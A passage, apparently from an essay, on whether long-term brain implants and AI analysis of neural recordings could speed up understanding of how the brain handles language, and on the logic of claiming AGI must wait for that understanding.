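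Long-term implants may offer a way around this. In January 2024, the company Neuralink implanted a device with 1,024 electrodes in its first patient, in a brain area that controls the hand. The participants in the study of nonsense words had implants in speech areas and could work with researchers for months or years. If thousands of people receive such implants for medical reasons, neuroscientists will have far more recordings of people talking, and AI will be good at analyzing them. That could plausibly reduce the time needed to explain how the brain handles a sentence from centuries to decades, though not the time needed for a cell-by-cell description.

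Anyone who argues that AGI must wait until we understand the brain can't also count on the rapid progress Amodei forecasts, because the AI in his forecast would already be AGI by most definitions. If that AI arrived first and then explained the brain, the argument would be wrong. If AGI does have to wait, neuroscientists will have only weaker systems to help them, and the work will go more slowly than he predicts.
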